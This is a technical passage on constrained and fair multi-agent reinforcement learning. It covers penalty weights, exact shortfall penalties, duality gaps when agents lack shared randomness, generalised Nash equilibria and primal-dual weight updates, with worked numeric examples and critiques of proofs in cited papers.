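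For the non-convex case, Ramirez and colleagues use the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. We can think of cos x as lost reward and sin x as unfairness, so increasing x recovers reward but makes the outcome less fair. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where the lost reward is about 0.87.

A learner that minimises cos x + c × sin x never reaches x = π/6, whatever the weight c. If c is below 1, it goes to x = π/2, where unfairness is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, it goes to x = 0, where unfairness is zero but the lost reward is 1. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie. Using the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58 here, as the weight doesn't help, because at that weight x = π/6 gives the largest sum in the whole range.

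Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for this problem in advance would require knowing the trade-off curve around the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first. Neither their example nor A, B and C shows how often this problem arises with trained agents.

If the agents share a random signal, they can use a lottery to reach averages between those of A and B. Playing A in 30% of runs and B in the other 70% gives an average index of 0.85 and an average total of 9.8, which is more than C earns. This satisfies an average guarantee but breaks the per-run requirement in the 30% of runs where the agents play A. A fixed weight doesn't reliably produce this lottery either. At λ = 12, every lottery between A and B scores 20, including the one that always picks A. At any other weight, the agents always play A or always play B.

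In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with a single agent. The agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns a reward and then leads to failure. Their limit on risk allows the risky action with probability 10%. When the penalty for failure is below 10, the best policy always takes the risk, and above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the risk scores the same. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks in which some risk is acceptable.

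### The cost of finding a weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a small image classifier that should keep at most half of its connections active. The penalty is a weight times the share of active connections. They repeat an experiment from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), where Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues objected that tuning the penalty by trial and error gives no direct control over the share a model reaches. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Ramirez and colleagues then tried weights in between, getting 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. They accepted this last result, from the seventh complete training run, because it was within one percentage point of the target.

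The accepted model is slightly over the limit, while the runs at 39.0% and 46.9% had already met it. Ramirez and colleagues kept searching because removing too many connections can make a model less accurate. But training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so getting closer to the target gained almost nothing here. The experiment is good evidence that hitting a target takes repeated runs, but not that overshooting it makes a model much less accurate.

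In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a simple classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty fixed penalty weights from 0 to 100. The fourteen smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or higher. Between two neighbouring weights, 1 and 2.15, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached the 70% target with 84% accuracy.

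The adjusted weight settled at 1.83, so a fixed weight close to that might have worked as well. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might find one, but they argue that the useful range is narrow and that a designer can't tell from the task where it lies. A weight compares quantities in different units, and its effect is rarely proportional to its size, so knowing a good value for one task is little help in choosing one for the next. With several requirements, the designer has to tune all the weights together, because each one changes the effect of the others.

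### How a requirement turns into a trade-off

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty makes it harder to hold anyone to a requirement. They imagine a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap between groups. If its developers lower the penalty weight to gain accuracy, they relax the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning, and they may report the accuracy without mentioning the gap. With an explicit constraint, they would have to raise the permitted gap, which would visibly change the problem.

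This objection is about what a team writes down, so the team can answer it without changing the training method. It can train with a fixed weight, announce a threshold of 0.85 and test the finished policy against it. Anyone can then see whether the policy passes and whether the team has changed the threshold. In the example with A, B and C, the agents choose A at λ = 10 and would fail this test. At λ = 20 they choose B and pass, but the test cannot show that C would also have passed and earned more.

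### Penalising only the shortfall

The fairness term so far rewards every increase in the index, even when the requirement has already been met. Classical penalty methods charge only for violations, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude them from their criticism. Applied to the example, such a method maximises

total reward − λ × max(0, 0.85 − index).

A falls short by 0.35 and scores 14 − 0.35λ. B and C meet the threshold, so they keep their full scores of 8 and 9. C therefore beats B at any weight λ, and it beats A at every λ above 5/0.35, or about 14.3.

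The units still matter, because doubling all rewards doubles the smallest sufficient weight to about 28.6, and a weight of 20 again selects A. But a designer can now allow for this by choosing a much larger weight, which would have forced an even split under the earlier formula. Raising the threshold to 0.95 also changes the result, because C then falls short by 0.05 and any weight above 20 selects B.

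Mathematicians call a penalty exact if, at some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the shortfall penalty is exact for convex problems in which some solution meets the requirement with room to spare. Write R* for the best return of any fair policy and m for the Lagrange multiplier. The argument has three steps:

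1. By convexity, an unfair policy that misses the threshold by s can return at most R* + m × s.
2. The penalty subtracts λ × s, so the policy scores at most R* − (λ − m) × s. If λ is larger than m, this is less than R*, and every unfair policy loses to the best fair one.
3. Fair policies pay no penalty, so their ranking stays the same and the best of them wins.

The weight has to be strictly larger than m. If the two are equal, unfair policies can tie for the highest score, although some statements of the result, including one by Milosevic and colleagues themselves, allow equality. In the lottery between A and B, m is 12. If the penalty applies to the shortfall of the average index, a weight of exactly 12 gives every lottery with an average index below 0.85 the same score as the best permitted one.

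Convexity is needed only for the first step, to guarantee that a finite m exists. The penalty can therefore also work in non-convex problems, as it does with A, B and C. The weight has to exceed the largest ratio of extra return over R* to shortfall among the unfair policies. For A, this ratio is 5/0.35.

The form of the penalty matters as much as its weight. Squaring the shortfall punishes large violations most, but *CSPO*, a 2026 paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties of this kind typically need an infinite weight to match the constrained problem.

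The lottery between A and B shows why. Suppose the requirement applies to the average index, and the agents can choose any mixture. They then give up 12 units of reward for each point of index. The table gives the average index the agents choose at different weights.

| Term added to the average total | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ × index | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
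| −λ × shortfall | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| −λ × shortfall² | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.844 |

A shortfall of s adds 12s to the reward, while the squared penalty subtracts only λs². The gain is larger when s is small enough, so the agents settle at a shortfall of 6/λ, which shrinks as the weight λ grows but never reaches zero.

Logarithmic barriers have the opposite problem. They grow without limit as a policy approaches the threshold from the fair side, so they keep the agents further from the threshold than necessary. Milosevic and colleagues point out that a fixed barrier of this kind changes the solution and can lower the reward.

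### Penalising each unfair run

An average shortfall is awkward to use as a reward because it can't be measured from a single run. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) penalise individual runs instead. They limit the total cost the agent may incur in a run, and add the cost so far to the agent's observations so that it can tell how close it is to the limit. They subtract λ times the total cost from the return of any run that exceeds the limit, and leave other returns unchanged.

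They then derive a weight λ that is large enough. Let U be the best return of any policy, and W the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit. The policy that is optimal under the penalty must score at least W after the penalty, because otherwise the policy that never exceeds the limit would beat it. Its return before the penalty is at most U, so its average penalty is at most U − W. The average cost from runs over the limit is therefore at most (U − W)/λ, which shrinks as λ grows.

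The same reasoning gives a per-run fairness guarantee for the best solution. Suppose every run with an index below 0.85 costs the team a flat charge of λ. The optimal policy's probability of an unfair run is then at most (U − W)/λ. In the example, U is 14 and W is 9, so a charge of 100 keeps the probability at or below 5%. (With only A, B and C to choose from, any charge above 5 rules out A entirely. The general bound also covers environments in which bad luck can make a run unfair.)

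A designer who doesn't know U and W exactly can replace U with any upper limit on the possible reward, and W with the return of any policy known to be fair in every run. If the even split is the only such policy the designer knows, 8 replaces W and the penalty has to be 120. This is often the most practical way to find a sufficient weight without solving the constrained problem first.

Jiang and colleagues' result for limits on average cost is less general than it looks. The sufficient weight is (U − W)/φ, where φ is the limit minus the largest average cost that runs within the limit can contribute. If some policy can have a cost exactly equal to the limit in every run, φ is zero and no finite weight satisfies the theorem.

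The theorem also guarantees only that the solution meets the average limit, so a better solution that meets it may exist. A penalty on individual runs applies to every violation, even though an average limit allows some. In the example, penalising each run's shortfall with a weight above 14.3 leads to C and a total of 9, while an average requirement would allow the lottery that earns 9.8. As the weight goes to infinity, the problem becomes one where no run may exceed the limit. This strictness is an advantage when a fairness requirement has to hold in every run.

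### What can still go wrong

A sufficient weight may be finite but very large. Suppose the two agents can also reach D = (10, 4), which has a total of 14 and an index of about 0.845. D misses the threshold by only 0.005, so its shortfall penalty is small, and the weight needed to select C rises from 14.3 to about 967. A flat penalty avoids this, since any penalty above 5 rules out both A and D. But it is the same for a narrow miss as for a wide one, so the agents get no reward for moving closer to the threshold and may never find a fair policy.

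A penalty that arrives late can need an even larger weight. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty is enough to make the best controller avoid failure whenever it can, and that any larger penalty also works. But the penalty their formula gives grows exponentially with the delay before a failure, because the agent discounts later rewards. Fairness scores that arrive at the end of an episode are discounted in the same way. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, a penalty at the end counts for less than 0.7% of its nominal size. If the task rewards come near the start, the weight of 14.3 has to rise to about 2,200. Jiang and colleagues cancel the discounting by dividing the penalty at step t by γᵗ.

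Choosing a very large weight to be safe creates problems for the learning algorithm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shortfall penalty in a version of PPO that evaluates each new policy on data from the previous one, which introduces an error. They prove a worst-case bound on this error that grows in proportion to the weight. The weight therefore has to be larger than an unknown multiplier, but not so large that the error overwhelms the learning. They report that a single fixed weight worked well across their tasks after they put the learning signals on a common scale. *CSPO* adds that large weights make gradient estimates noisier and can lead to overly cautious policies.

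Noise also affects the penalty. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains that a learner has to estimate both the size of a violation and the direction that reduces it, and combining the two estimates can introduce bias. Suppose a policy's true average index is 0.86, but estimates from small batches of runs range from 0.80 to 0.92. The learner will penalise the policy in some batches even though it meets the required average of 0.85. Estimates that are too high don't cancel this out, because the penalty never drops below zero.

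Finally, the theorems describe the best solution to the penalised problem, which training may not find. Suppose the agents have learned A, and reaching C requires both to change at once. If either changes alone, the outcome is (5, 0). With a shortfall penalty of weight 20, A scores 7, C scores 9 and (5, 0) scores −2, so agents that learn in small steps have a reason to stay at A even though C scores higher. Raising the weight doesn't help, because A and (5, 0) have the same index and receive the same penalty, so (5, 0) always scores below A.

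Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks with an exact penalty and a cost limit of 25. The final average cost was within the limit on six tasks, including a humanoid walking task where it was only 1.2, but it was about 38 and 53 on the other two. Their exactness theorem applies to an idealised version of each training step, so actual training can exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem.

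Penalties can still work well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods found useful policies that met the safety constraints and outperformed a well-known algorithm designed for constraints. In the grid world that Jiang and colleagues used, an agent had to reach a goal without crossing too many pits. Penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all performed well, while a weight of 0.001 made little difference. Although that range is wide, they list having to tune the penalty for each new environment as a limitation of their method.

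### When fairness is a preference

Ramirez and colleagues consider penalties more suitable than constraints when a quantity is a preference, one goal among several, or a rough proxy with no clear threshold. They also accept that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough and is easy to add to standard training software. Constrained methods can be harder to run, since their adjustable weights may oscillate instead of settling. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may not meet it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness.

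A fixed weight sets an exchange rate between fairness and reward, which makes it unreliable for enforcing a threshold but suitable for expressing a preference. Suppose uneven work leads to overtime and sick leave, and an operator estimates that each 0.1 drop in the fairness index does as much harm as losing 1.2 units of reward. A weight of 12 represents that trade-off correctly. If A starts to earn much more, switching to A is the right decision, because the extra reward outweighs the harm. The penalty then follows the operator's preference, although the estimate may be wrong and the agent who gets nothing may disagree.

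A strict threshold can also misrepresent what people want. Requiring a fairness index of at least 0.85 rules out D = (10, 4) and selects C = (6, 3), although both agents would be better off with D. Maximizing the total reward plus 20 times the index selects D. An operator who would also choose D doesn't regard 0.85 as a strict requirement.

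## What changes when agents act independently

The lottery between A and B in the previous section earned more than C and still met the average requirement. But agents can play it only if they all see its result. In most cooperative teams, the agents choose their actions separately after training. Each agent can still randomise, but it doesn't know the results of the others' random choices.

When agents act independently, their joint policy is called a product policy, because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. Suppose two agents have one shift to cover, and each should work half the time. If they share a coin toss, agent 1 can work on heads and agent 2 on tails, so exactly one of them always works. If each tosses its own coin, both work a quarter of the time, and neither works another quarter of the time.

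*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves that no product policy can reproduce this kind of either-or arrangement, but that agents can reproduce it exactly if they all see the same random number. They don't have to exchange messages. Each value of the number selects one product policy, so the team plays a mixture of product policies.

The agents can draw the number once before a run, or a coordinator that knows only what every agent knows can issue random instructions during it. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) proves that both methods can produce the same behaviour if the number of possible observations is finite. A designer can therefore use whichever is easier, for example by giving all the agents the same random seed.

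### Why product policies are not convex

A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. Each of the two natural ways to describe a product policy lacks something that the guarantees for weighted sums require.

One way to represent a joint policy is to list the probability of every joint action. Expected reward is then a weighted average, but the set of product policies isn't convex. "Agent 1 works" and "agent 2 works" are both product policies, but averaging their probabilities gives the policy where a shared coin flip decides who works, which isn't a product policy.

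The other way to describe the policies is to list each agent's own probabilities. Averaging two product policies then always gives another product policy, but its reward can differ from the average of their rewards. In the example, under the average policy each agent independently works with probability 1/2, so the shift is sometimes uncovered. A proof that combines convexity from the second description with simple averaging of rewards from the first will go wrong, and this error has appeared in published work.

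### A game in which every weight misses

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 and receive the same reward, which is 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. If both choose 2, there is also a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 1/2. Alatur and colleagues are interested in safety, but the cost could equally measure unfairness.

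| Joint policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Each chooses 2 with probability 0.71 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| A shared coin picks "both 1" or "both 2" | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth row is the best permitted product policy. If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq and the expected cost is pq. For a given cost, the reward is highest when p = q, where it equals 3 − 2p + 3p². As p rises from zero, the reward first falls, because the agents' choices differ more often, and then rises. The cost limit caps p at √½, or about 0.71, where the reward is only slightly above the 3 that the agents get by always choosing action 1.

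Suppose the agents maximise reward minus λ times cost. "Both 1" scores 3, "both 2" scores 4 − λ, and different choices score 2. If λ is below 1, the agents always choose action 2, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, they always choose action 1 and earn 3. If λ is exactly 1, these two policies tie at 3, while the best permitted product policy scores only 2.59, so no value of λ leads the agents to choose it.

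The duality gap measures this failure. For any weight λ, consider the highest value that any policy gives to

reward + λ × (1/2 − cost).

No permitted policy can earn more than this value, since the second term is never negative for such a policy. Each weight therefore gives an upper limit on what the agents can achieve within the rules: 4 at λ = 0, 3.5 at λ = 1 and 4 at λ = 2. The lowest of these limits, 3.5, is the value that the weighted problem promises. The best permitted product policy earns 3.09, so the gap is about 0.41. (One line in the proof by Alatur and colleagues gives 3 instead of 3.09, but the gap is positive either way.)

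With a shared coin, the agents earn exactly the promised 3.5, but only because the limit applies to the average over runs. In half the runs, both agents choose action 2. If the limit of 1/2 applied to each run, they could never both choose it, and they could earn at most 3, with or without a coin.

A penalty on only the excess, like the shortfall penalty in the previous section, also avoids the problem. If the agents lose λ times the amount by which their expected cost exceeds 1/2, the best permitted product policy scores highest overall whenever λ is above about 1.83. But as before, a single run doesn't show the excess.

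### The gap is the value of a shared coin

In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) explain where the gap comes from. They describe a policy by how often the team is in each state and takes each joint action there, with later steps counting for less. Write f for these frequencies. For two agents, a policy is a product policy if and only if, in every state s and for every pair of actions a and b,

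f(s, a, b) × f(s) = f(s, a) × f(s, b).

Here f(s, a) is how often agent 1 chooses a in state s, whatever agent 2 does, and f(s, b) is how often agent 2 chooses b there, whatever agent 1 does. In a game with one state, the shared coin that picks "both 1" or "both 2" fails this test, because for "both 1" the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The condition is quadratic because it multiplies unknown quantities together, while everything else in the problem is linear. Chen and colleagues point out that no efficient algorithm is known for general problems that combine linear and quadratic equations in this way. The difficulty comes from having both several agents and a requirement. With a single agent, the quadratic condition disappears, leaving a linear program that computers can solve efficiently. A team without requirements is also manageable, because some deterministic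 policy is always best, and deterministic policies are product policies.

The same reasoning shows that the duality gap is the value the team loses when its agents cannot share randomness. Once the weight is fixed, the agents only have to maximise a score, so a deterministic policy is optimal and shared randomness cannot improve on it. The weighted problem therefore gives the same upper bound with or without shared randomness. A team with shared randomness can reach this bound because it can act like a single agent, for which the gap is zero. The gap is positive exactly when every optimal policy of a team with shared randomness requires that randomness.

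Chen and colleagues give an example in which the loss is large. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step and earn 1 when they match. With a discount factor of 1/2, perfect matching earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. "Both 0" and "both 1" must each contribute at least 1/8 to the discounted total. We can read this as a fairness rule for two agents who want to meet but prefer different places, with each place getting at least a sixteenth of the discounted time.

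With a shared coin, the agents always match and earn 2. Under the best product policy, each agent chooses 0 with probability 1/4, or each does so with probability 3/4. They then match 5/8 of the time and earn 5/4, so the duality gap is 3/4.

This example assumes that agents' policies depend only on the current state. There is only one state, so the agents can't keep track of time. If they could count steps, they could both choose 0 at the fourth step and 1 at every other step. The fourth step has a weight of (1/2)³ = 1/8, which is just enough to meet the requirement for "both 0". The agents would always match and earn 2 without a coin. A schedule agreed in advance, such as a rota for dividing up work, can therefore replace shared randomness in some problems.

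### What the gap does to training

Chen and colleagues analyse a primal-dual algorithm, which raises the weight on a requirement while the agents violate it and lowers the weight while they meet it. After training, the algorithm randomly picks one of the policies it went through. According to their theorem, the expected reward of this policy eventually comes close to or exceeds that of the best permitted product policy. The bound on violations is weaker. The sum of the expected violations, each multiplied by the highest weight the algorithm may put on that requirement, can remain as high as 2Δ however long training lasts, where Δ is the duality gap.

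The matching example confirms that the violations can persist. The algorithm alternates between a policy that always chooses "both 0" and one that always chooses "both 1". Each breaks one of the requirements completely, so every policy the algorithm could pick is forbidden.

The example also shows that the bound is too strong as stated. A product policy can exceed both requirements by at most 3/8, and for that margin the theorem's formula gives a maximum weight of about 14.7. At that weight, a violation of 1/8 counts as about 1.83, which is above 2Δ = 1.5 and doesn't shrink with longer training. The error seems to be in the last part of the proof, which compares the algorithm's weights with a reference weight. This comparison requires a fixed reference, but the proof changes it from one policy to the next.

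With a fixed reference, the argument still limits how far the average over all the training policies can fall short. But the agents can play this average only if they draw a training policy together before each run, which again requires shared randomness. In the example, this draw picks "both 0" about half the time and "both 1" otherwise, which meets both requirements and earns the full 2.

Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm without weights. If the current policy violates a requirement by more than a set tolerance, the agents take a step toward meeting it. Otherwise, they take a step to increase reward. In the matching example, this algorithm ends up close to the best product policy if it starts in a suitable region and takes small steps.

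A second example reverses the result. The agents now earn a reward only when both choose 0, and they must match at least 90% of the time. Always choosing 0 is best and meets the requirement. The primal-dual algorithm finds this solution in one iteration, because maximising the reward alone is enough to reach it.

The algorithm without weights can fail here. Suppose agent 1 starts by choosing 0 with probability 0.9, and agent 2 starts by choosing 0 with probability 0.1. They rarely match, so agent 1 moves towards 1, which agent 2 usually chooses, while agent 2 moves towards 0. Their probabilities change at the same speed until both reach 0.5, so they end up matching only half the time. Chen and colleagues prove that this algorithm never meets the requirement if the two starting probabilities add up to 1.

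This failure arises because each agent works out its improvement as if the other will stay the same. The duality gap is not the cause, since it is zero in the second example. The theorem for this algorithm therefore has a different error term, which measures the difference between the effect of a joint action and the sum of the effects of each agent's own action.

### Theorems that claim there is no gap

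Some papers claim to prove strong duality, meaning a duality gap of zero, for teams whose agents act independently. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) makes this claim for agents that see only part of the environment, may remember everything they have observed and done, and have "no common randomness". Khan and Subramanian's longer paper from the same year, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, repeats the claim.

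Memory can close some gaps, as the rota did, so their result does not conflict with the examples above automatically. A fair test is to repeat the game from Alatur and colleagues forever, with discounting, and let the agents remember the past. Measure every frequency by its share of the total discounted weight. The average reward is then

3 + (frequency of "both 2") − (frequency of different choices).

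To earn the promised 3.5 within the limit, the agents must always choose the same action, and "both 2" must have a frequency of exactly 1/2. If the discount factor is 1/2, the first step carries half of the total weight, so the agents can do this by both choosing 2 at the first step and 1 from then on.

If the discount factor is 0.4, the first step carries 60% of the weight. Independent agents can be certain to match at that step only if neither randomises. Choosing "both 2" there makes the average cost at least 0.6, which is over the limit. Choosing "both 1" there leaves only 40% of the weight for "both 2", so the average reward is at most 3.4. The gap is therefore positive, although the theorem covers every discount factor between 0 and 1. The same argument works for any factor below 1/2.

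The proof in the shorter 2023 paper mixes the two descriptions of a product policy. It lets each agent draw a policy at random, independently of the others, and treats the set of these independent draws as convex. It also assumes that the expected cost of an average of policies equals the average of their expected costs, which is true only when the joint probabilities are averaged, and that requires a shared draw. In their 2025 paper, Khan and Subramanian write that earlier results show joint randomisation to be necessary in general for strong duality. This corrects their position, which now agrees with the counterexamples.

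Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, also claim strong duality for agents whose independent policies depend only on the current state. Their theorem requires that each agent can always bring the team within the limit by some margin, whatever the others do. The game from Alatur and colleagues meets this condition because either agent can bring the cost to zero by choosing action 1. But the game has a positive duality gap, which contradicts the theorem. The proof again assumes that the possible frequencies of joint actions form a convex set, which is true only with shared randomness.

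Their condition does give a zero gap in the narrower case where all other agents' policies stay fixed, because the remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the condition this way, although it describes the condition as too strong for its own robots.

The algorithm from Feng and colleagues also outputs a policy drawn at random from those it produced during training, and they prove that the expected violation shrinks towards zero. Suppose the algorithm is run on the game from Alatur and colleagues and finds the highest-scoring equilibrium at each weight. The weight climbs to 1 and then oscillates around it, so about half the training policies are "both 2". If the agents draw one policy and keep it, there is about a 50% chance that it exceeds the limit by 1/2. If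 they instead make a new shared draw before every run, the result is the same as tossing the shared coin, which earns 3.5 and meets the average limit.

These theorems therefore conflict with the counterexamples only for product policies, not for teams with shared randomness. Mixing policies also helps in other settings. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent in an uncertain environment if the agent may choose among policies at random and some policy strictly satisfies the requirements.

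Training can return a forbidden policy even with a gap of zero and the right weight, as Khan and Subramanian acknowledge in their longer 2023 paper. In the two-action game, for example, "both 1" and "both 2" tie at λ = 1, as A and B did at λ = 12 in the previous section.

### An unfair plan that no agent can leave

So far, the problem has been which policy scores highest. Two independent agents can also get stuck at a lower-scoring policy, as with A and C in the previous section, when reaching a better one requires both to change at once. Suppose each agent chooses whether to specialise or share the work.

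| Choices | Team reward | Jain's index | Reward + λ × index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both specialise | 10 | 0.5 | 10 + 0.5λ |
| Both share | 9 | 1 | 9 + λ |
| One specialises, one shares | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5λ |

When λ is above 2, sharing has the highest score. But if both agents specialise, one that switches alone loses 10 points whatever λ is. "Both specialise" is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. "Both share" is an equilibrium too, so the outcome depends on where the agents start and how they learn.

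A larger weight still has some effect. An agent gains from sharing if it expects the other to share with a probability above

10 / (19 + λ/2).

This is about 0.53 at λ = 0, 0.34 at λ = 20 and 0.08 at λ = 200. Agents that start by sharing half the time learn to specialise if λ is 0 and to share if λ is 20. But once both agents always specialise, neither has a reason to change, whatever the weight.

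The timing of the fairness term can therefore determine the result. If its weight started at zero and rose during training, as in FairMarket-RL, undecided agents would learn to specialise, and raising the weight later would not change this. A weight of 20 from the beginning would lead them to share.

Continued exploration can help the agents move from specialising to sharing. If each agent keeps trying to share 10% of the time, a weight above 162 makes sharing worthwhile. An algorithm that changes both policies at once can also move them there directly. A third option is a fairness measure that rises when only one agent switches. If one agent's switch raised the index from 0.5 to 0.7, switching alone would be worthwhile at any weight above 50.

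The same game also has a duality gap if the index must average 0.85. With a shared lottery, the agents can share in 70% of runs and specialise in the rest, for an average reward of 9.3. The best permitted product policy is to share every time, which earns 9.

### Equilibrium under a shared requirement

A shared constraint changes what counts as an equilibrium. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, the joint policy satisfies the constraint, and no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy without violating the constraint. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) calls this a constrained Nash equilibrium.

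If the index has to reach 0.85, "both specialise" is no longer an equilibrium because it breaks the requirement, but "both share" is. Any policy that really is a generalised Nash equilibrium therefore meets the fairness requirement, which no penalty weight could ensure in this example. In the research described here, the requirement usually limits an expected total cost, so the guarantee holds on average.

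The definition doesn't help agents whose joint policy is already unfair. If one agent specialises, the index is 0.5 whatever the other does, so neither agent can restore fairness alone. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, describe the general problem that when some agents break a shared limit, the others may have no permitted response. Debreu proved in 1952 that such equilibria exist, but he assumed that every agent always has a permitted response. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove existence without that assumption, in games where each agent's problem is well behaved while the others stay fixed. But they don't show how agents can get from a forbidden policy to an equilibrium. In this class of games, just finding a permitted joint policy is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works.

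Their own algorithm therefore starts from a permitted policy and uses a logarithmic barrier to keep the agents within the limit while each improves its own policy. A permitted starting point is often easy to find for fairness, since a programmer can write an even split or a rota by hand. Starting there seems a better use of prior knowledge than starting from random behaviour and hoping a penalty leads the agents to a fair outcome.

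Alatur and colleagues also start from a permitted policy. In each round, every agent looks for the best permitted change to its own policy, and the algorithm adopts the change with the largest gain, stopping when no agent can gain much. They prove that the algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium in potential games, where a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy. The simplest potential game is a team with a shared reward. Jordan and colleagues let agents learn at the same time instead of taking turns, with each agent observing only the state and its own actions, rewards and costs.

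None of these methods guarantees a good equilibrium. In the two-action game, "both 1" is a generalised Nash equilibrium with a reward of 3, since an agent that switches alone gets 2. If the turn-taking algorithm starts there, it stops immediately and misses the reward of 3.09 that a product policy can earn. In another equilibrium, agent 1 always chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses it half the time. The reward is again 3, but only agent 2 holds back to keep the team within the limit. If holding back disadvantages the agent that does it, the team needs a separate requirement on how the agents share that burden.

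## Adjusting the penalty weight during training

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty weight can let the training program search for it. The Lagrangian method, or primal-dual method, raises the weight while the agents fall short of the fairness threshold and lowers it while they exceed it:

1. Choose a threshold τ and a starting weight λ, often zero.
2. Train the agents to maximise total reward + λ × (index − τ).
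3. Run the trained agents and measure their index.
4. Add η × (τ − index) to the weight, where η is the step size. If the result is negative, use zero instead.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new weight.

With J for the index, step 4 is

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η × (τ − Jₖ)).

Under a fixed weight, the threshold had no effect on the agents' behaviour, but here it determines whether the weight rises or falls. Deep-learning programs usually alternate small changes to the policy with slower changes to the weight, rather than waiting for training to finish in step 2. The slower changes give the policy time to respond.

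### Fairness by taking turns

In the earlier example, the agents could reach A = (14, 0), B = (4, 4) or C = (6, 3), and the index had to be at least 0.85. They chose A at weights below 12 and B above 12. The table shows what happens if the weight starts at zero, the step size is 10, and the agents play A when A and B tie.

| Rounds | Weight in each round | Agents play |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, 3.5, 7, 10.5 | A |
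| 5–6 | 14, 12.5 | B |
| 7 | 11 | A |
| 8–9 | 14.5, 13 | B |
| 10 | 11.5 | A |
| 11–12 | 15, 13.5 | B |
| 13 | 12 | A |
| 14 | 15.5 | B |

The weight then returns to 14, and rounds 5–14 repeat forever. The agents play A in three of every ten rounds and still never play C. This gives an average index of 0.85 and an average total of 9.8, the same as the shared lottery.

The averages end up close to the target because the weight accumulates past shortfalls. Summing the updates shows that the total shortfall, minus any surplus, is at most the current weight divided by η. In the example, the weight never exceeds 15.5, so this total never exceeds 1.55. Over 1,000 rounds, the average index is therefore at least 0.848.

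But one agent gets nothing in 30% of rounds, and it is always the same one. The alternation gives that agent an average return of 2.8, less than the 3 it would get in every round under C. The other agent averages 7, and the team's total is 0.8 higher than under C.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) separates these cases by counting violations in two ways. Soft violation lets surpluses cancel shortfalls, while hard violation adds up only the shortfalls. In ten rounds of the alternation, seven surpluses of 0.15 cancel three shortfalls of 0.35, so the soft violation is zero. The hard violation is 1.05, and it grows by that amount every ten rounds the agents play.

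### Step size, starting weight and cap

A smaller step size narrows the swings of the weight but not those of the policy. At η = 1, the weight stays between 11.85 and 12.35, but the agents still jump between A and B. Smaller steps also make the weight slower to adjust at the start. From a weight of zero, the agents play A for 35 rounds at η = 1 and for 343 rounds at η = 0.1. Starting too high also causes a delay. From a weight of 100 with η = 1, the agents play B for nearly 600 rounds before trying anything else. *CSPO* reports similar behaviour when PPO trains simulated robots with an adaptive weight. High starting weights often made the robots too cautious, and low ones could lead to long violations or oscillating costs.

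Oscillation can also come from delay. The weight keeps rising until the violation ends, so it overshoots if the agents respond slowly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the ordinary update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. They damp the swings by adding a term for the current violation and another for how fast it is growing. This helps with delay, but it can't stop the alternation between A and B, because no weight makes the agents choose an index of 0.85.

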